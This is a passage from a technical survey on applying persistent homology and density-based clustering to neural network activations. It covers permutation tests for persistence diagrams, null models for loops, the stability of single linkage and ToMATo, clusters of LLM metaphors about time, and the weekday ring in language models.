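- *Ratios.* For independent samples, the distribution of death-to-birth ratios converges to a limit that does not depend on the sampling density, according to Bobrowski and Škraba (2026), in *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles*. *Universal topological statistics on triangulated singular spaces* (2026) extends the theorem from Euclidean space to spaces with corners and junctions.
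- *The largest ratio.* Bobrowski and Škraba themselves proved that, in the Čech filtration, the largest accidental ratio for loops grows like ln n / ln ln n, times a constant that depends only on the dimension. They conjecture the same for Rips.

Nobody has proved the Gumbel formula, and every p-value in the example depends on it.

The proof about the largest ratio also shows why long accidental loops are rare. Making one with the fewest points requires spacing them evenly around an empty circle. In the Čech filtration, a ratio of 10 takes about 31 points, which would all have to land in the right places by chance. As the sample size n grows from a thousand to a million, the largest accidental ratio should grow by a factor of only about 1.5. The ratio of a real hole grows like n^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension, so over the same range it grows by a factor of 1,000 for a curve but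 only 1.6 at dimension 14. More data therefore help greatly in separating real loops from accidental ones when the activations lie near a curve, but hardly at all at the dimensions found in the middle layers of some language models.

Activation studies often have only a few hundred points, far fewer than the experiments used. The p-values in the weekday example are therefore extrapolations, and a researcher should check them against simulated point clouds of the same size.

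### Comparing groups of diagrams

Many claims about networks compare conditions, such as two training objectives, rather than describe a single bar. Robinson and Turner (2016), in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis*, test such claims by shuffling the condition labels. Suppose a researcher has five training runs with each objective and one diagram per run. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of diagrams and uses the distances within each group to measure how tight the grouping is, then repeats the measurement for every other way of dividing the ten diagrams into two groups of five. The p-value is the share of all groupings that are at least as tight as the real one.

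Ten diagrams can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three runs per objective, there are only ten possible splits, so the p-value cannot be below 0.1.

If the diagrams are independent and both groups come from the same distribution, the test produces false positives at the stated rate, whatever that distribution is. Overlapping subsamples of one point cloud are not independent, and comparing two layers of the same network on the same prompts requires a paired test. Robinson and Turner know of no theorem guaranteeing a small p-value when the groups differ. Different objects can also produce similar diagrams.

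Murris, Stolz and Borgwardt (2026), in *From Persistence to Survival*, compare two groups of persistence diagrams by treating the length of each bar as a survival time. They pool the bars in each group and apply the log-rank test, the standard way to compare survival between two groups of patients. Their method, STRAND, also reports how large the difference is, for example as a difference in median bar length. In simulations with two diagrams per group, it detected a difference in H1 in 91% of cases.

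That power comes from counting bars instead of diagrams, which can be misleading because all the bars in one diagram share the same points and so tend to be long or short together. In *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings*, Bagchi, Majhi and colleagues (2026) drew two groups of 40 diagrams from the same distribution, with about 160 bars per diagram, and varied how much the scale of the bars differed between diagrams. Since both groups came from the same distribution, every rejection was a false positive, and the intended rate was 5%.

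| Variation in scale between diagrams (standard deviation) | Standard log-rank test | Log-rank test with shuffled diagram labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.20 | 54.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.35 | 71.4% | 4.4% |

Murris and colleagues had looked for this problem, but the standard test agreed with a shuffling test in at least 99% of their simulations, probably because their simulated diagrams varied little in scale. The overall size of activations can easily differ between training runs, which lengthens or shortens every bar, so a study of networks should shuffle whole diagrams. On brain scans from 436 people, the standard test with a correction for the scanning site gave p = 0.005, but shuffling gave p = 0.56.

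Bagchi and colleagues also developed a test that uses landmarks, which are reference points in the plane of births and deaths. They turn each diagram into a vector of how strongly its bars respond to each landmark. The test compares the average vectors of the two groups and gets its null distribution by shuffling the diagrams' group labels. The landmarks have to come from separate data, because choosing them from the diagrams under test would invalidate the result.

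A test that uses only bar lengths can miss a difference in births. When Bagchi and colleagues moved every birth and death in one group up by the same amount, the bar lengths did not change, and the log-rank test with shuffled labels rejected in only 5% of cases, which is its false positive rate. Their two landmark methods rejected in 89% and 100% of cases. When they lengthened the bars instead, the log-rank test rejected in 91% of cases and the landmark methods in 96% and 17%. Births are essential for weekday activations because a ring and a circle of clumps differ mainly in the birth of the loop.

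Such tests need more diagrams than most studies of networks have. With clouds of 200 points, one of the landmark tests distinguished one loop from two in 45% of trials with 20 diagrams per group, and in 83% with 50. A negative result can therefore be weak evidence that two groups are the same. On the brain scans, neither landmark method found a significant difference between autistic people and controls. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that they would need about 3,400 people, eight times as many as they had, to confirm a difference of the size they measured.

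### Which null suits activations

A researcher can test whether one loop in one layer is real, which group tests cannot do, by simulating many clouds that lack the claimed structure. *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology* mentions this comparison with a null model as a common need. The researcher records the largest ratio of death to birth in each simulated cloud and counts how many match or exceed the observed ratio. If two of 199 simulated clouds do, then p = (2 + 1)/200 = 0.015. Using the largest ratio in each cloud also corrects for the number of bars.

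The simulated clouds have to go through the same processing as the activations. Then, if a projection followed by cosine distance creates a loop in the real data, it also creates one in the simulated clouds, and the loop will not count as significant.

| Simulated data | What they keep | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | The number of points and coordinates | The cloud is not uniform noise |
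| Gaussian with the same covariance | The spread in every direction | Spread and linear correlation do not explain the loop |
| Activations with each coordinate shuffled across prompts | The set of values in each coordinate | The coordinates depend on one another |
| Activations from the same network with random weights | The prompts and the architecture | Training produced or strengthened the loop |

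Uniform noise is too weak a baseline. In thousands of dimensions its points are almost equally far apart, so every accidental loop has a death-to-birth ratio close to 1. Almost any real point cloud will look unusual by comparison, whether or not it contains a ring.

Shuffling coordinates has the same weakness. It removes the correlations that confine activations to relatively few directions, which makes the distances more alike and shortens the accidental bars. A Gaussian blob with no hole could therefore pass this test. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, even though rotating the cloud would not change its barcode. Shuffling the principal component scores instead avoids most of these problems, because it roughly preserves the spread in each direction. This shuffle turns a ring in two components into a filled square that is denser near its edges.

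For the claim that a layer contains a loop, the Gaussian with matched covariance is the best default of the four. Its samples have accidental bars of realistic length, and it replaces a ring lying in a plane with a round blob without a hole. *Topological Structures in the Space of Treatment-Naïve Patients with Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* similarly used simulated Gaussian data to support its model of how long accidental loops and voids last. However, any strongly non-Gaussian cloud can fail to match it, including seven clumps on a circle.

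Testing whether weekdays form a continuous ring therefore requires a stricter null model that removes the continuity between days. The researcher can simulate points around each day's average activation, using the same covariance as the real activations for that day. If the real loop is born no earlier than the simulated loops, the data do not favor a ring over seven clumps.

An untrained network is the right comparison for a claim about learning. Random weights would give the seven day names unrelated vectors, at nearly equal distances from each other, so a calendar ring should not appear. The researcher should use several random initialisations and compare ratios instead of bar lengths, since training can change the size of the activations.

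Testing whether a loop of the days of the week follows calendar order is simpler. The seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and direction. If the order were random, the days would fall in calendar order with probability 1/360, or about 0.003.

### Layers, degrees and models

A study that tests H1 and H2 in 32 layers of four models runs 256 tests. If none of the models had any real structure, about 13 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction would require p-values below 0.0002, which takes at least 5,119 simulated null clouds per test, or about 1.3 million barcodes in total. The universal null distribution needs no simulation, because its p-values come from a formula, but its cut-off also rises. Searching 32 layers with 200 bars each raises the required ratio in the weekday example from 3.26 to 5.3, so the ring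 with a ratio of 3.46 would no longer pass.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers with similar activations. With label shuffling, the researcher can instead apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the most extreme result in any layer, and compare the most extreme result from the real labels with these. In the example with five training runs per objective, this method can still reach p = 0.008. Bonferroni over 32 layers would require p = 0.0016, which is impossible with only 126 groupings.

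Overlap also makes agreement between tests weaker evidence than it appears. On the brain scans, the two landmark methods' statistics had a rank correlation of 0.94 across shuffles, so Bagchi and colleagues warn against counting them as separate evidence. Similarly, a loop that passes in ten consecutive layers does not count as ten separate discoveries.

A researcher who tests a loop under several analysis settings needs to correct for multiple testing only if they pick the best result. If they decide beforehand that the loop must be significant under every combination of settings, they need no correction, because requiring every test to pass makes a false positive less likely.

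## Clusters at one scale and at every scale

Researchers who claim that a network stores inputs in separate clusters usually rely on an algorithm that returns one grouping of the activations. Each of these algorithms has a setting that determines how coarse the grouping is.

| Method | What the analyst fixes | How the method groups points |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | The number of clusters, k | Places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest |
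| Fixed radius | A distance ε | Joins any two points within ε, directly or through other points |
| DBSCAN | ε and a minimum number of neighbours | Does the same, but only points with enough neighbours within ε can link others, and isolated points count as noise |
| HDBSCAN | A minimum cluster size and a number of neighbours | Runs the DBSCAN procedure over a range of ε and keeps the clusters that are most stable across it |

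H0 persistence with its spanning tree gives the whole single-linkage hierarchy, while a fixed radius gives only the connected components of the Rips complex at that scale.

### Six points on a line

Six points at 0, 1, 10, 11, 30 and 31 have gaps of 1, 9, 1, 19 and 1 between neighbours, so the finite H0 bars end at 1, 1, 1, 9 and 19.

| Scale | Clusters | Length of the range | Ratio of its ends |
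|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Six single points | 1 | Undefined |
| 1 to 9 | {0, 1}, {10, 11}, {30, 31} | 8 | 9 |
| 9 to 19 | {0, 1, 10, 11}, {30, 31} | 10 | 2.1 |
| 19 and above | All six together | Unlimited | Unlimited |

An analyst who joins points within a distance of 5 finds three clusters, and one who joins points within 12 finds two. Both are correct at the scale they chose. If the points were houses along a road, with distances in kilometres, a person on foot might reasonably count three settlements and a driver two.

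The whole hierarchy shows the disagreement but does not determine which answer to report. Two clusters last longer in absolute terms, and three last longer by ratio. The same disagreement arises with k-means, which minimises the sum of squared distances from points to their centres. That sum falls from 935 with one cluster to 101.5 with two and 1.5 with three, so the largest absolute drop comes at two clusters and the largest proportional drop comes at three (ignoring the trivial answer of six).

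Absolute length measures how far points can move without eliminating a stage. The three-cluster stage survives if every point moves by less than 2, and the two-cluster stage if every point moves by less than 2.5. The ratio does not depend on units, and the same stage has the largest ratio if all distances are raised to the same power, as happens when switching between Euclidean and cosine distance for activations of equal length. If merges at 1, 9 and 19 came from cosine distances, the Euclidean merges would be in the proportion 1 : 3 : 4.4, and three clusters would last longer in absolute terms as well.

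More data does not resolve the disagreement either. Filling in each pair with extra points moves the first merges towards 0, so the ratio for three clusters grows without limit, but in absolute terms two clusters still score higher, 10 to 9.

Kleinberg proved that no rule for turning distances alone into a single grouping can satisfy three reasonable conditions. Multiplying all distances by a constant should not change the clusters, every possible grouping should be the result for some data, and shrinking distances within clusters while stretching those between them should not change the clusters. A fixed radius violates the first condition, a fixed number of clusters violates the second, and choosing the stage with the largest ratio violates the third. Moving the last pair from 30 and 31 to 1,000 and 1,001 only stretches distances between clusters, but it raises the ratio for two clusters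 to 110 and changes the result from three clusters to two. As Martínez-Pérez explains in *A Density-Sensitive Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2012), the theorem does not apply when the number of clusters is part of the input, and Carlsson and Mémoli studied the corresponding question for methods that return a whole hierarchy.

### Single linkage is stable but prone to chaining

Carlsson and Mémoli proved that single linkage is stable and is the only hierarchical clustering method that satisfies three basic conditions they set. Two points merge at the smallest scale at which a path connects them with no hop longer than that scale. Each hop is a distance between two points, so if no distance changes by more than ε, no merge scale does either. This result is more informative than stability of the H0 bars because it covers which points merge as well as when.

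Other common linkage methods lack this property. Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their furthest members. With points at 0, 1 and 2.01, it merges the first two at scale 1. If the third point moves to 1.99, the middle point merges with the third first, and the first two points merge only at 1.99. Moving one point by 0.02 has almost doubled the scale at which the first two merge. Under single linkage, they merge at 1 in both cases. Average linkage, which uses the mean distance between members of the two groups, is also unstable.

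The weakness of single linkage is chaining, its tendency to merge two groups whenever a few points bridge the space between them. Adding one point at 20.5 to the six on the line splits the gap of 19 into two gaps of 9.5. There are then four clusters from scale 1 to 9, three from 9 to 9.5, and one after that, so the two-cluster stage, which was the longest, disappears.

Martínez-Pérez proposed a repair that uses only the distances and a whole number α. A tightly packed group produces high-dimensional simplices in the Rips complex, so their dimension roughly measures density. Suppose two groups each have eleven points, all within distance 1 of one another, and only one pair of points across the groups is that close. At scale 1, each group forms a simplex of dimension 10, and the link is an edge of dimension 1. The method merges two groups only if α times the dimension of a simplex spanning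 them is at least the smaller of the groups' dimensions. With α = 3 the groups stay apart at this scale, and with α = 10 they merge. Martínez-Pérez proved that the method separates dense blocks joined by a single edge, which average and complete linkage can fail to do. A second version adds a condition for blocks joined by isolated points or smaller groups.

### Clusters as peaks of density

Another way to avoid chaining is to define a cluster as a density peak, a region where points are more concentrated than in its surroundings. A thin bridge between two dense groups has low density, so it hardly affects the peaks on either side. Chazal, Guibas, Oudot and Skraba introduced ToMATo, an algorithm that uses this definition, in 2013. It estimates the density at every point, links the points into a neighbourhood graph, and processes them from densest to sparsest, tracking connected pieces as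 H0 persistence does. A piece is born at the density of its peak and dies at the density of the point where it meets a piece with a higher peak. The difference is the peak's prominence, which is its persistence measured in density instead of distance.

For example, eight points in a row, each linked only to its neighbours, might have densities 2, 8, 5, 1, 3, 2, 9 and 4. The peaks are 9, 8 and 3. The peak of density 3 meets the group around 9 at density 2, so its prominence is 1. The peak of density 8 meets that group at density 1, so its prominence is 7. The peak of density 9 never dies. ToMATo merges every peak whose prominence is below a threshold τ into its higher neighbour, so any τ between 1 and 7 gives two clusters.

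The guarantee depends on a clear gap of this kind. If every prominence is either below d₁ or above d₂, and a second density estimate differs from the first by at most ε everywhere, with ε no more than (d₂ − d₁)/16, then any threshold inside the gap gives the same number of clusters for both estimates, and the clusters match one to one. Points whose density is more than 3ε above the level at which their cluster merges stay in the matching cluster, but points closer to that level may switch. The condition is strict, since the gap from 1 to 7 in the example allows an error of only about 0.37 in densities that go up to 9.

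*TOMATOMP* (Andrianirina and Carrière, 2026) lists the method's main weaknesses. The user has to choose the neighbourhood graph, a few points with badly wrong density values can destroy the clusters, and the algorithm can use only one function at a time.

The user also has to choose τ. The usual approach is to run ToMATo once, sort the prominences and put τ in the largest gap. This has the same problem as the six points. With finite prominences of 20, 12 and 4.5, the largest gap is between 20 and 12, so the rule keeps one peak besides the highest. If the middle value rises to 12.3, the largest gap is between 12.3 and 4.5, and the rule keeps two.

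*AuToMATo* (Huber, Kališnik and Schnider, 2024) replaces the gap rule with a bootstrap. The algorithm measures the bottleneck distance between the original persistence diagram and the diagrams of many resamples. It finds the value that only a small chosen share of these distances exceed, then keeps only the peaks whose prominence is at least twice that value, as with the confidence band around the diagonal. This is valid for large samples if the bootstrap distances behave like the true error. With default settings, AuToMATo often matched or beat other algorithms even when they used their best settings. Its cluster count includes only the peaks that the sample is large enough to confirm, so it may rise with more data.

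### Varying density and distance together

*Stable and Consistent Density-Based Clustering* (Rolle and Scoccola, 2020) shows that a hierarchy can be unstable because the analyst holds one parameter fixed. The paper starts from a clustering with two parameters, a distance t and a density threshold k. This clustering keeps only the points with at least k neighbours within t and joins kept points that lie within t of each other. Fixing k and varying t gives robust single linkage, which is closely related to HDBSCAN, while fixing t and varying k gives a hierarchy over density levels, much like ToMATo's.

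Fixing t can make the hierarchy change completely when the data barely move. Suppose t is fixed at 5 and two dense groups are exactly 5 apart. If one group moves away by 0.01, no edge connects them at any density level. If it moves closer by 0.01, they are connected at every level where the bridging points remain. Fixing k causes similar trouble, and so can small changes in the fixed value.

They solve this by varying both parameters along a line, so that the distance scale shrinks as the density threshold rises. They prove that the resulting hierarchy changes in proportion to the change in the data, whatever distribution the data came from. It also changes little when the analyst picks a slightly different line. As the sample grows, it converges to the true hierarchy of density levels for any continuous density that is zero outside a bounded region.

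The guarantee also holds for a single grouping if its prominences have a gap. When the line is shallow enough, the clusters before and after a change in the data match one to one, provided the change is smaller than a third of the gap. However, the measure of change includes the Hausdorff distance, so one distant outlier counts as a large change. The analyst must still choose the line and the threshold.

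Andrianirina and Carrière avoid choosing one line with ToMAToMP, an algorithm that runs ToMATo along a family of parallel lines through the space of several functions, such as a density estimate and a graph scale. It matches the clusters on neighbouring lines and assigns each point to the cluster in which it appears most often. If the prominences have the same gap on every line and the lines are close enough together, the number of clusters equals the number of prominent peaks, and points that lie well inside a cluster on all the lines stay in it. Unlike ToMATo, ToMAToMP doesn't require the user to tune the radius of the neighbourhood graph, and its clusters are robust to outlying function values.

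A gap on every line is a strict requirement, since a peak that is prominent on some lines and minor on others does not meet it. The computation can also be slow, because the worst-case number of steps grows with the cube of the number of nodes and edges in the graph. A graph of 4,096 activations, each linked to 16 neighbours, has at least 32,768 edges, so the worst case is more than 10¹³ steps.

### Density peaks in answers to exam questions

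Doimo and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed use of density peaks on language models. They looked for clusters in the same MMLU activations whose intrinsic dimension they estimated. They compared activations from questions asked alone, from questions preceded by up to five solved examples, and from a fine-tuned model. Their clustering algorithm, Advanced Density Peaks, estimates the density around each activation from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour, using the intrinsic dimension to convert the distance into a volume. It then finds the density peaks and the saddles (the densest points on the border between neighbouring clusters).

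To identify which peaks are real, a merging test compares a peak's log density with that of the saddle, and merges the two clusters if the difference is not significant at a confidence level Z, set to 1.6. Because the test compares logarithms, it follows the ratio convention, with the threshold in units of statistical error. With 16 neighbours, each density has a relative error of about 25%, so a peak must be roughly twice as dense as the saddle to remain a separate cluster.

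Llama-3-8B's middle layers have an estimated dimension of 14, and in 14 dimensions doubling the density shortens the distance to neighbours by only about 5%. The H0 bars inside a density peak and at its edge would therefore have nearly the same length, so single linkage would hardly distinguish them. A density method can find clusters that a Rips barcode does not show, but those clusters depend on small differences in distance.

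In the first half of Llama-3-8B's layers, the algorithm found 60 to 70 peaks when the prompt included solved examples, close to the 57 subjects in the dataset. It found fewer than 40 for questions asked alone and for the fine-tuned model. After layer 16, the number fell to 10 to 20.

Doimo and colleagues measured how well the clusters matched the subjects with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings agree no more than chance and 1 when they are identical. For Llama-3-8B, the highest value in any layer rose from below 0.27 with no examples to 0.82 with five. With five examples, the highest value was 0.72 for Llama-3-70B and 0.63 for Mistral-7B. In layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, 75 of the 77 clusters each had more than 80% of their points from one subject.

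The merging test could have produced this contrast by erasing small but real subject clusters when the prompt had no examples. To check, the researchers set Z to 0, which keeps every local maximum as its own cluster. The clusters for plain questions and for the fine-tuned model still mixed many subjects. The five-example clusters changed less as Z varied from 0 to 4. The contrast therefore does not depend on a single choice of Z.

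The clusters' agreement with subjects may come partly from shared text. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so all five-example prompts on a subject probably repeat the same text in some order. The density estimates may also be unreliable. Doimo and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, and the fine-tuned model's peak dimension is 21.

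The peaks also formed a hierarchy, with medicine next to biology and mathematics next to physics and chemistry. The researchers built this hierarchy with a form of average linkage, which can produce different branches after small changes in the data, so it is reassuring that similar groups appeared in several models.

Activations can carry information without forming clusters. In the late layers of Llama-3-8B, the agreement between clusters and answer letters was about 0.25 after fine-tuning and below 0.05 with examples in the prompt, although accuracy was similar. A linear readout can separate the four answers even when activations lie close to the boundaries between them and form no distinct peaks.

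### HOLE and noisy images

The November 2026 version of *HOLE* applies H0 to classifiers whose inputs have known labels and draws linked diagrams showing how the labelled clusters merge as the scale grows.

HOLE uses the labels to choose the scale with the highest value of 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Purity is the share of points that belong to the majority class of their cluster. Homogeneity, in HOLE's definition, is the share of points that lie in the largest cluster of their own class. As the scale rises and clusters merge, purity never rises and homogeneity never falls.

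This score is high even when no images have merged. With 200 images in ten equal classes, leaving every image as its own cluster gives a purity of 1 and a homogeneity of 0.05, for a score of 0.715. In layers 0 to 6 of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the chosen scale left 194 to 199 clusters among 200 images, so almost nothing had merged. Layer 9 scored about 0.74, barely above 0.715. Layer 11 scored about 0.93, with 33 clusters, and its homogeneity of 0.87 is good evidence that the classes separate there. Its purity is little evidence of this, because purity was 0.95 or more in every layer, including those where almost nothing had merged.

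The noise tests compare clean images with corrupted ones. In layer 11, HOLE measured the following, averaged over three samples of images:

| Images | Accuracy | Clusters | Purity | Share of a class in its largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 88.7% | 58 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 68.3% | 128 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Severe motion blur | 81.8% | 94 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
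| Severe fog | 75.8% | 94 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Severe JPEG compression | 80.0% | 89 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

HOLE interprets these results as classes breaking into fragments instead of mixing. But its diagrams for a separate test with Gaussian noise show classes merging at smaller scales than they do for clean images. Both can be true of the same activations, since a class can be in fragments at a small scale and part of a mixed cluster at a larger one. The score favours purity, so it tends to select a scale at which classes have not yet mixed. Reporting both measures over the whole range of scales would show how much fragmentation and mixing occur.

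Salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels reduced the transformer's accuracy from 96.0% to 62.0%, and most classes merged into one cluster early in the filtration. In a separate test, Gaussian noise reduced its accuracy only to 91.5%. Salt-and-pepper noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, from 89.5% to 10.0%, which is chance level.

HOLE also repeated its analysis on ten samples of 200 clean images. After it removed small clusters, layer 11 had 9 or 10 clusters every time, close to the true number of classes. Before this filtering, the count at the first scale examined ranged from 18 to 52. The unfiltered count also rose with the number of images, from 23 with 250 images to 464 with 2,000, while accuracy stayed near 96%. Chaining is a likely cause. With more images, some are bound to fall between two classes, and keeping the classes apart then requires a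 smaller scale, which leaves many outlying images as separate clusters. So the count of about ten clusters depends on the filter and the sample size as well as on the network.

### Do metaphors about time form two clusters?

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that the responses formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They took this as a sign that different models converge on the same ideas. A separate embedding model turned each response into a vector, so the vectors are not activations of the models that wrote the metaphors. The published plot shows the first two principal components of these vectors.

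In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 responses from 15 newer models on each of twelve topics, and 2,150 responses about time from 43 of the models in the original study. In their own data, the first two components captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components. They then counted clusters in 128 dimensions with three methods. The first fits a mixture of distributions on a sphere, each concentrated around one point, and chooses how many to use by weighing fit against complexity. The second is HDBSCAN. The third is a spectral method that takes the number of clusters from a gap in the eigenvalues of a neighbour graph.

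| Method | 750 new responses about time | 2,150 original responses | Samples of 750 original responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16 to 18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Spectral method | 14 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

With the main settings, every method found more than two clusters on both full sets of responses. The results were less clear on smaller samples of the original responses and with coarser settings. On all 2,150 responses, HDBSCAN found two clusters when the minimum cluster size was 50, and the spectral method found two when each point was linked to 50 neighbours.

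Schaeffer and colleagues ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on their own twelve topics with different settings. The typical number of clusters fell from about 32 to 4 as the minimum cluster size rose from 5 to 50, and 11% of the runs gave two or fewer. The mixture model never gave a number near two. However, such models can split clusters too finely in high dimensions, and in one check 32, 66 and 67 clusters scored almost equally well.

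As with the six points on a line, the number of clusters in these results depends on the scale, and two is one possible answer. None of the three methods produces a persistence diagram of the responses, though HDBSCAN works from a closely related hierarchy. A ToMATo diagram could replace much of the sweep over settings, because it shows the prominence of every density peak at once. If two clusters dominated, two peaks would be far more prominent than the rest. If prominence declined gradually, any cluster count would depend on the threshold the analyst chose. The bootstrap in AuToMATo could then test how many peaks the sample supports.

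The plain Rips barcode would be less suitable here. In the new data, 132 of the 750 responses listed several metaphors, and these responses probably lie between the groups they mention, where they would cause chaining. H0 bars also don't show cluster size, and a "primary" cluster should be large.

A barcode of these embeddings cannot establish how many ideas the responses contain. Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity distinguishes pairs of responses that share an idea from pairs that do not, using ideas that a language model assigned from the text alone. The median score across 15 prompts was 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many clusters may therefore reflect phrasing or the style of a particular model.

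For this reason, their strongest evidence comes from labels rather than distances. A language model read each response and recorded what it compared time to. Of the 2,150 original responses, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% (71 responses) weaving or a tapestry. Of the new ones, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with some counted under both. Coarse settings can divide the embeddings into two groups, but the weaving metaphors that Jiang and colleagues named as the second cluster appear in only those 71 original responses. The labels support the broader claim that models converge on one metaphor, but contradict the description of two main ones.

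## Loops, tori and the question of continuity

Researchers agree that language models arrange the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order, but they disagree about whether a model represents anything on the arcs between the days.

### The weekday ring

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found rings using sparse autoencoders, which split each activation into a few dictionary directions. They grouped directions that point in similar ways, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group gave a ring of the days of the week in order, and two others gave rings of months and of twentieth-century years. Mistral 7B had rings for days and months.

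To test whether models use the ring, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activations to a unit circle. They moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on that circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation.

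This is good evidence that the models use a two-dimensional representation of the day, but it does not show that the representation is continuous. Engels and colleagues' definition of a multi-dimensional feature does not require continuity, and they note that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. To look for intermediate points, they ran phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" through Mistral 7B. At layer 30, the early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next, which they took as a sign that the ring follows a continuous notion of time.

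They also moved the activation to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle and recorded which day the model ranked highest. That day depended mainly on the angle. However, the model could only answer with one of seven days, so a map of its answers would consist of sectors whether the model treats the angle as continuous or as seven separate states.

### Seven points on a unit circle

The loop through seven equally spaced days on a unit circle lasts from 0.87 to 1.95 because only three distances occur between the days. The distance is 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.87 between neighbours, 1.56 between days two steps apart, and 1.95 between days three steps apart.

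| Scale | Edges | Triangles | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.87 to 1.56 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.56 to 1.95 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.95 and above | 21 | 35 | 1 | 0 |

At scale 1.56, each new triangle joins three consecutive days. The seven triangles form a closed band around the circle, so the loop survives. The three sides of a triangle that covers the centre span seven steps in total, so at least one side must span three or more. Sides that long first appear at 1.95, when the loop dies.

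The loop dies earlier on a densely filled ring, at 1.73, because each side of a triangle can span exactly a third of the circle.

Both arrangements have a long H1 bar, but their H0 bars differ. If the prompts form seven tight clumps of 100, one for each day, 693 of the 699 finite H0 bars are very short and the other six have a length of about 0.87. If the same 700 points lie evenly around the ring, all 699 bars have a length of about 0.009.

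The days in a real model are not evenly spaced. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring day averages. On a unit circle, these angles correspond to distances of 0.75 to 1.00. The six narrower gaps would each end an H0 bar, and the loop would be born when the scale reaches the widest gap of 1.00.

### Does anything lie between the days?

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 2, moved activations along it, and measured how strongly a small further change affected a late layer. Earlier work had found that activations from real inputs tend to lie where small changes have little effect. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended towards the centre and beyond the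 ring like spokes.

Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to changes along the ring at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 for Mistral and 1.3 for GPT-2 XL. With all directions of change combined, the ratios fell to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so in GPT-2 XL the pattern appears only along the ring.

Moving an activation around the curve at layer 2 changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Moving it at layer 28, near the output, changed the output more smoothly. A 2026 study by Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at a late layer, found smooth changes and fitted a continuous curve. Gupta and colleagues argue that this smoothness comes from intervening so close to the output.

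They repeated the test of Engels and colleagues with explicit clock times. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Even if each day's activations spread 6.3 degrees to both sides, about 39 degrees of the average 51-degree step between neighbouring days would stay empty. On a unit circle, a typical long H0 bar would then end at 0.66 instead of 0.87.

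The model represents the time of day almost entirely in directions perpendicular to the plane of the ring. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance in the off-ring direction that separates late from early prompts shifted the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other.

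The arcs do not seem to represent uncertainty between two days. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inwards along one day's spoke as the stated uncertainty grew. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt committed to one day. The evidence is clearest for days two or three steps apart. In additional tests with other wordings, the clusters for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly, and a position on the arc would be the most natural way to represent uncertainty between those days.

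The results were messier on natural web text. Activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. The researchers then replaced the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating them around the ring.

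Persistent homology would have worked poorly on these data. If the raw scatter is roughly Gaussian, about 70 of the 32,799 excerpts would lie within a tenth of the loop's radius from its centre, enough to fill the loop early in the filtration. Subtracting the averages would restore the loop, but the H0 bars would still not reveal seven clusters. With about 4,700 excerpts per day, around ten would lie within 0.05 of the midpoint between two neighbouring days, so single linkage would join the clusters at a small scale. A method based on density peaks would find the seven groups easily, because the density at that midpoint would be only about 4% of that at a cluster's centre.

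The evidence for discrete states has limits too:

- *Output words.* The weekday words in the output account for part of the sensitivity pattern, which weakened but did not disappear when the researchers excluded them.
- *The meaning of low sensitivity.* Gupta and colleagues say it is not yet clear that low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that real inputs produce.
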